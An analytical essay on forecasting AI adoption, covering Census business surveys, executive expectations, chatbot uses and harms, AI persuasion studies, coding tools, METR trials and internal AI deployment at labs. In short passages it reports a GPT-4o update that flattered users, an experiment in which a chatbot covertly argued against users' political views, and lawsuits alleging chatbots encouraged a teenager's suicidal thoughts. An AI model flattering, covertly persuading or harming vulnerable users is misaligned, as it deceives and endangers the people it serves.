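A task that AI could do may still be too expensive to automate. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond AI Exposure* that exposure scores can't predict the pace of automation because they measure only overall potential. The researchers estimated the costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 23% of the wages that employers pay for visual tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, predicts that firms will first automate the tasks where doing so already saves money. Automation will then slow until AI gets much cheaper or someone finds a new way to sell it.

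In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for, and so can automate part of a task rather than all or none of it. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last because it takes disproportionately more data and computing power.

Suppose a factory pays people $100,000 a year to inspect parts. A system that does 70% of the work costs $30,000 a year, and one that does 95% costs $90,000. The cheaper system saves $40,000 a year after costs, and the better one saves $5,000. The factory should buy the cheaper system and keep some inspectors, even though AI could do nearly all of the work. An exposure score would be the same whichever system the factory bought.

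To apply the model, Li and colleagues identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with them, partly to find out how accurate a system would have to be. They estimate that if each firm develops its own system, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for visual work. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread the development cost over the whole economy. The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different models, so the lower figure does not mean automation has become less attractive.

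Both papers calculate what firms would gain by automating rather than recording what firms did. They are a better guide to specialised systems than to chatbots, because suppliers already share each chatbot among millions of users. Cost can't be the main reason that one person uses a free chatbot and another person in the same job doesn't.

### Firms' plans for the next six months

Firms know about their own budgets, rules and staff, which exposure scores leave out. Since September 2023, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The survey covers 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau contacts 200,000 of them at a time. Anyone can check the expectations against the answers given six months later.

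*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares American businesses' predicted and actual AI use with data from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they expected. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, their predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

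An error of 2 points is large when only about 5% of firms use AI. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or by about 1.6 points every six months. A forecaster who predicted no change over each six-month period would have missed by about 1.6 points on average, so an average error of up to 2 points does not by itself show that firms' plans are informative.

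According to figures from the same paper reported by TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. For every 100 firms using AI at the start, a no-change forecast would have been 14 too low and the firms' own forecast was at least 11 too high, so the firms' forecast was little or no better than assuming no change.

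Firms later predicted their AI use more accurately. At the end of 2025, about 18% used AI and just over 20% expected to use it within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% used it. Their expectations were about 1 point too low, while a no-change forecast would have been about 3 points too low. However, the share had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, so a forecaster could have ignored firms' plans, added half of that rise to 18%, and predicted about 20%.

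Some firms that plan to use AI don't, and others start without having planned to. These errors cancel in the national total, so even a very accurate total would not show that individual firms can predict their own use. The errors cancelled less well within industries. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and in professional services still underestimated how much their use would grow.

A change in the survey question makes older forecasts hard to score. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and administration. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a surge in use. The rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional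 services, so no single correction would make the two series comparable. A mid-2025 forecast that 12% of firms would use AI by early 2026 might have been right on the old question but would look at least 5 points too low on the new one.

Short trends can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. On the new question, the rate for these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

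Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the October rates were between 21% and 24%. About 95% of American firms are that small, so the rate for all firms was probably about 23%. This is at the top of the 20% to 23% range that businesses had expected between December and May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so their recent plans still look accurate. The higher rate among large firms also fits Li and colleagues' cost argument, because a large firm can spread the cost of developing a system over more work.

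Firms have been less successful at getting the results they wanted. In 2019 the Census Bureau asked early adopters why they had used AI, and Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with what happened later in each industry. In industries where firms had wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. The clearest link was between wanting to offer more goods or services and faster productivity growth. The data cover whole industries, so individual adopters may have achieved more than this comparison shows.

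### Executives' expectations for the next three years

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects over a longer period. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

| Average across the four countries | So far | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 75% |
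| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Effect of AI on productivity | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Effect of AI on employment | about 0 | −0.7% |

The executives reported that AI raised productivity by 0.3% over the previous three years. A no-change forecast would predict another 0.3% over the next three, but the executives expect almost five times that. American executives expect 2.3%, after reporting less than 0.3% so far. The share of firms using AI is expected to rise only from 69% to 75%, so nearly all of the expected gain has to come from firms that already use AI getting more out of it.

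Yotzov and colleagues consider executives well placed to judge how AI will affect their firms, and show that executives have accurately forecast their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. That record is weak support for the AI forecast, because executives plan sales and staffing every year and see the results, but few have seen AI change their firm's productivity.

In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years. Less than a year later, they expected a 1.4% reduction. American executives expected a 1.2% reduction, while American employees who answered the same question expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

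The three years end around the beginning of 2029, and even then these forecasts will be difficult to score. The Census Bureau can ask whether a firm used AI, but nobody can observe how productive the firm would have been without it.

### Four figures for AI adoption in late 2025

A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that 40% of Americans would be using AI at work by the end of 2025 could have been right, far too high or far too low, depending on which survey was used to check the forecast. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares four estimates from November and December 2025.

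| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Census Bureau's survey of businesses | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
| 41% | Survey of workers by Bick and colleagues | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
| 54% | Atlanta Fed's survey of executives | Share of the workforce at firms that use language models |
| 78% | Atlanta Fed's survey of executives | Share of the workforce at firms that use any kind of AI |

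Different measures of AI use can give very different figures for the same set of firms. For example, suppose nine firms have five workers each and a tenth has 155. If only the large firm uses AI, and 80 of its workers use it themselves, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 78% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it.

Real firms are similarly unequal in size. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees. Allen thinks the gaps probably exist mainly because the surveys sample different groups and count different things.

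Firm size can't explain the whole gap between 18% and 78%, though. Weighting the Census Bureau's October 2026 rates by each size group's share of employment gives about 34%. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees had reported using AI, the result would be about 68%, below the 78% that executives reported almost a year earlier.

The questions must therefore also matter. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included image creation, machine learning for data processing, and robotics. Such a list can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

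Surveys of workers disagree too. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found that about one in five respondents used AI for work. If those respondents included people without jobs, that would explain some of the gap with the 41% figure. The 41% also includes people who use AI rarely. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. AI's share of work hours, which the LEAP panel forecast, is lower still.

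Payment records don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put the share of businesses using AI at 46.6% in early 2026. But Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, and its customers may be more interested in new technology than the average firm. Its data also miss anyone who uses a free chatbot.

Chat logs are no more consistent about which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and found correlations of only 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10. The three companies' figures also correlated poorly with each other.

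Part of the problem is that the companies classify chats without knowing the user's job. When an economics professor asks for help with data for a paper, the work belongs under research in O*NET, but the chat looks like data analysis. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats fall under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. This matters for forecasting because some economists have used chat logs in place of exposure scores.

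Comparing each survey with its own earlier results is safer than comparing levels across surveys. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of workers using generative AI rose fairly steadily, from 31% in November 2024 to 41% a year later and 45% in May 2026. The Census Bureau's AI use rate for all firms was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

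The Census series now has another break. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison points out that the new question also gives different examples, such as generative SI for marketing and SI-powered pricing. The Bureau was due to publish the first results on 5 November. The unfamiliar name could make some firms answer no, while the more concrete examples could remind others that they do use it. Because the Bureau changed both at once, a rise or fall in the reported rate would be hard to interpret.

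## Chatbots: expected harms and unexpected uses

Surveys of workers leave out most of what people do with chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that by July 2025 more than 70% of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work, up from 53% about a year earlier. Exposure scores can't be used to predict these uses because they are built from lists of job tasks, so forecasters had to imagine what people would do with a chatbot outside work.

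In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions that conversations with a chatbot seem to feed) surprised most observers. Many people had expected election manipulation soon, but it had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide in 2025.

### Five forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Some people did write down what they expected. Søren Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, published his forecast in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three other forecasts come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, a press release by the research firm Gartner, and OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-4o model.

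| Made | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Østergaard | Chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis | Doctors and journalists described such cases in 2025, though the cause is often unclear |
| Oct 2023 | Altman | AI will be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence | AI out-persuaded champion debaters in a 2026 study |
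| Jan 2024 | World Economic Forum | False information is the most severe global risk of the next two years | AI fakes had little visible effect on the 2024 elections |
| Feb 2024 | Gartner | Traditional search volume will fall by 25% by 2026 | Google said in May 2025 that its searches were still growing |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | Users might form social relationships with AI and need less human contact | A third of young people in a 2026 survey had used AI as a companion; the effect on human contact is unknown |

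The five forecasts show that companionship and delusions didn't surprise everyone. Forecasters had precedents to go on. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA and was dismayed to see people confide in it, and Replika, an app that offers an AI friend, dates from 2017. But five forecasts are too few to give a success rate, especially as people tend to remember forecasts for how they turned out.

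Neither Østergaard nor OpenAI said how common the problem would be, though. A long enough list of possible harms written in 2023 would include nearly everything that has since gone wrong, along with many things that haven't. A company could not have used such a list to decide which harm to prepare for first.

Gartner's figure of a quarter looks much too high. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and about 21% of them sought information, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That is roughly 530 million requests a day, or around 4% of the 14 billion or so searches Google was handling daily. A message isn't quite the same as a search, and other chatbots add to the total, but 4% is still far below a quarter. Google had also started to put AI-written answers above its search results in May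 2024, so people could get one without leaving Google. The share of ChatGPT messages that seek information was still about one in five in October 2026, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

The fears about elections had some basis. In January 2024 thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording.

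People who looked for more cases that year found few. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 during the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major votes of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

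All three counts cover only material that somebody noticed, so they leave out fakes that nobody recognised and private conversations with chatbots. The counts are good evidence against a flood of AI fakes in public, but weaker evidence about anything less visible.

AI-made political content did become common one election later, in the 2026 midterms. American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies a 2024 figure of about $60,000 at most. Spending rose quickly towards the end of the 2026 campaign. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported at least $80 million in spending and at least 164 advertisements.

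The money for AI-made campaign ads in 2026 came from ordinary political groups, whereas much of the earlier worry was about foreign governments and anonymous tricksters. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Tadepalli argues that the advertisements didn't work, since Republicans lost badly and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. His other example is more informative. One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.

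### Persuasion in a study and in everyday use

Altman's 2023 post was a forecast of capability, and it came true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) randomly matched people with either an AI model or a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. Most of the conversations were about British policy, and the median length was 14 minutes. AI moved opinions about 5 points more than the human experts. In a separate test, it was also better than experienced campaigners at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

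Sceptics did less well on this question. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The charity result makes that prediction look doubtful, though it doesn't quite refute it, because many donors are glad to have given.

Many people also expected the danger to come from messages tailored to each voter. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which tailoring made little difference. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts.

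None of this predicts how much persuasion will happen outside a study, where nobody has to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the difference directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
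- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations. The open conversation's effect is about eight times that standard error. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate of the covert effect more precise, but probably not by enough to distinguish it clearly from zero.

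The gap has two plausible explanations. The policy may seldom have come up, since most people ask chatbots about other things, or covert arguments may be weaker than open ones. The first would leave more room for manipulation, because a company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, though this would risk annoying users, who can switch to another chatbot.

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to AI. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that such studies also do not address whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate.

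The text-message campaign's effect depends heavily on how many people reply. Out of 10,000 voters, 170 would. If all of them moved as much as the people in the open conversation, the campaign would change about 36 opinions, or 0.36 percentage points across everyone it contacted. But only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. If the rest were unmoved, the campaign would change between 4 and 7 opinions. The actual number is probably in between, because 14 minutes was enough to change opinions in the experiments.

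The need to reach people also limits the savings from AI. Simon reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than you would expect from the near-zero cost of running a chatbot.

A shift of 1 point could still matter if a company slanted a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so the shifts would partly cancel out in a vote, whereas a real manipulator would push everyone the same way. But changing someone's vote may be harder than changing their view of one economic policy, and a bias in such a popular product would be hard to hide.

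### Companionship and other personal uses

Most personal use of ChatGPT is ordinary. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, writing or information. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for about 10% of messages. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play.

Surveys give a very different impression. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to ask for advice and 33% as a companion. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% use chatbots for emotional or social matters, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

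These figures are compatible because one is a share of messages and the others are shares of people. If a third of ChatGPT's users sent all of the personal messages, and everyone sent the same number of messages overall, about one in 17 of that group's messages would be personal. The surveys also cover other products, including apps designed for companionship, and Gallup's respondents are younger than the average user.

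People can use AI as a companion without replacing their friends. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup says it can't tell whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

Some families say that chatbots have contributed to deaths. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies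 that it caused his death. Lawsuits about individual cases can't show how often such harm occurs.

Two months after the second suit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

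The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many people have these problems without using a chatbot. The estimates are also rough. Suppose a detector caught every case of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand. At a true rate of 0.07%, more than half of the people it flagged would be healthy.

### Why uses are hard to list in advance

More than two thirds of the rise in the non-work share of ChatGPT use came from existing users changing what they used it for, rather than from new users with different interests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes people using it for a wider range of tasks over time. Even a perfect survey of users in early 2023 would have missed uses they hadn't yet found.

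Companies also change the product in ways that alter how people treat it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company quickly brought the old model back for paying customers. The 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection did little to show how attached some users had become.

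A free chatbot lets people try uses they would never have paid for. Someone who would not buy a companion app or book a therapist can tell ChatGPT about a bad day while using it to plan dinner. A forecaster who looked only at sales of companion apps would have missed this use.

Other people's reactions are probably the hardest part to foresee. Google changed its search page, which kept some users from leaving. Voters ignored a campaign's chatbot, and they may ignore such messages even more often as more campaigns send them. A test of the model in 2023 could have shown that it could hold a sympathetic conversation or argue for a policy, but not whether 2% or 30% of people would use it that way.

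### Usage logs, surveys and incident reports as early signals

If nobody can list the uses of chatbots in advance, the best alternative is to notice them early. Usage logs are the most direct evidence because they record what people typed, not what they remember doing. But OpenAI's data on individual plans leave out business accounts and other companies' chatbots, including the companion apps where emotional use is likely to be heaviest.

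Trends in logs can also depend on how the company samples and classifies messages. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures OpenAI released in October 2026, in which work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. Work's share falls in both datasets, but in the earlier study it was already below 30% by July 2025, so anyone who joined the two would conclude that it had recently risen.

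Surveys cover all chatbots at once and can measure loneliness or friendships, which logs can't. Their main weakness as a warning system is that they include too few people to detect rare problems. If 0.07% of the people in a survey as large as Gallup's had signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 11 people across 16 countries. The answers also depend on how people interpret words such as "companion".

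The first sign of a rare and serious harm is usually a single case reported by a doctor, a journalist or a family's lawyer. Such a report can prompt a company to look for the problem in its own data. In September 2025, a week after the California suit, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October, the company released estimates of how many users were affected.

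Reports of single cases don't show how common a harm or use is, and striking stories spread further than dull ones. In 2025 a *Harvard Business Review* article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums such as Reddit. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that corrected their spelling.

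Companies' misuse reports have the opposite bias, because they include only what the company caught. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns reach real audiences. This may be evidence that AI propaganda doesn't work, as Tadepalli argues, but the clumsiest operations are also the easiest to catch.

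## Coding tools: fast adoption, fastest inside AI companies

Programmers took up AI faster than most other workers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. In November 2025, 12% of all American workers used generative AI daily. Stack Overflow's respondents may be unusually keen on new tools, but that could hardly explain a fourfold gap. Software development was also the largest use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, making up more than a third of its activity, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

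Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. But he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", meaning that coding would be the first use to take off.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was less sure about the longer forecast, saying that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI wrote "essentially all" of it. He expected programmers to still specify what an application should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

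He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's, which is the natural reading because the question was about jobs in general.

| Due | Claim | At Anthropic | In the wider industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2025 | 90% of code | Probably false for the company as a whole | False |
| March 2026 | Perhaps essentially all code | Probably false | False |

In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower figure, which is hard to reconcile with his claim unless he was counting differently or thinking of particular teams. Tokenfeed, a less reliable source, put the share at 90% around the same time. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's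 *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

So Anthropic probably took 15 to 18 months to reach 90%, while Amodei had predicted six at most. Relative to the time predicted, this is a bigger miss than Sergey Brin's forecast for self-driving cars, but Amodei was off by only nine months to a year.

Nobody counts all the code the industry writes. Google, which uses AI heavily, said AI wrote over 30% of its new code in April 2025 and about half in February 2026. Since Google was below 90%, the average company almost certainly was too. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a minimum for AI's share because it leaves out every other AI tool.

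### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the work

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. If AI does 90% of the coding and the engineer never has to check the code, the engineer saves 14.4 hours and works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all of the code, the engineer would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 24 hours of meetings, design and testing would remain.

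The amount of code is a poor measure too. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be over 4.5 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers probably didn't type that much, so Claude's share may have been closer to 98%, or the count may include other automatically generated code.

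Estimates of how much more the engineers got done are far below 45 times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Tokenfeed reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated a fourfold gain on average and that the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

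Anthropic has also tried to measure work directly, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026):

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
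| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

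Anthropic's own model rated the work, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective. Also, if most of the work was already at level 3 in the spring, a modest improvement could have lifted a lot of it over the cut-off to level 4 at once, and the share would have risen much faster than Claude's abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He may be right, but the series covers only about half a year, and the tasks that Claude doesn't yet lead may be the hardest to hand over.

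### METR's trials with experienced developers

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

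| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI, thought afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. With so few developers, the estimate of the slowdown is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but all of the forecasts were far outside that range.

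The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest. Most of them kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps because the work felt easier. It would have been correct to forecast that they would adopt the tool and find it useful, but not that they would work faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR distrusted both figures because some developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thought the real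 gains were likely larger. A forecast based on the first trial that AI would still slow programmers down in 2026 would probably have been wrong within months.

### Why programmers adopted AI so quickly

The people who build AI coding tools use them all day. An engineer at Anthropic who finds a fault in Claude Code can fix it or tell the person who will. Developers of radiology software don't read scans for a living, so they don't find its faults through their own daily work.

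Programmers can also test the code an AI tool writes. They can run it, and many projects have automatic tests that show within minutes whether a change has broken something. AI companies use the same kind of test to train their models, so being able to test code speeds up both the models' progress and their adoption.

Developers can also often start using a coding tool without asking a regulator or a customer, and many teams already had a colleague check every change before it took effect. A developer can discard a failed attempt, losing a few minutes and some computing time, whereas nobody can undo a driverless car's turn into a closed lane.

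Coding tools are easy to adopt in the same way as the electric motors that factories attached to their existing shafts. Reorganising the work around AI is slower. The Next Web describes human review as the new bottleneck, since people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic says that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed, but relying on Claude to check code requires more trust than having it write the code.

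Few other occupations have all of these advantages. Database architects come close, because they work in code and can test a design on a copy of the data. Mathematicians can use software that checks proofs, and a failed proof harms nobody. Security researchers know at once whether an attack works, though they need permission to try it on someone else's system. Chip designers can simulate their designs cheaply, but a mistake that reaches the factory is expensive. Some programmers lack these advantages too, such as those who write aircraft software, which has to pass certification.

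Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the work of database architects and data entry keyers. Data entry is easy to check against the original document, but clerical workers seldom choose their own tools, which may be why so few of them used AI in Bick and colleagues' survey. Adoption in data entry will probably depend on employers buying a system that does the work, so employers' plans and costs would be more useful to a forecaster than the number of keyers who use a chatbot.

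### Internal deployment

AI companies use their own models in their own work, including models they haven't released. Public figures on adoption barely capture this internal deployment. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal research platform in August 2026. The Census Bureau's survey would count Anthropic as one business that uses AI. A survey of workers might include a few of Anthropic's employees, but it would record only that they used AI. Neither survey would show how strong the models were or how much computing power each employee could use.

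OpenAI's researchers, like Anthropic's, use their own company's models in their work. The Decoder reports that they use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls these disclosures "patchy" and "voluntary". METR (2026) adds that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes.

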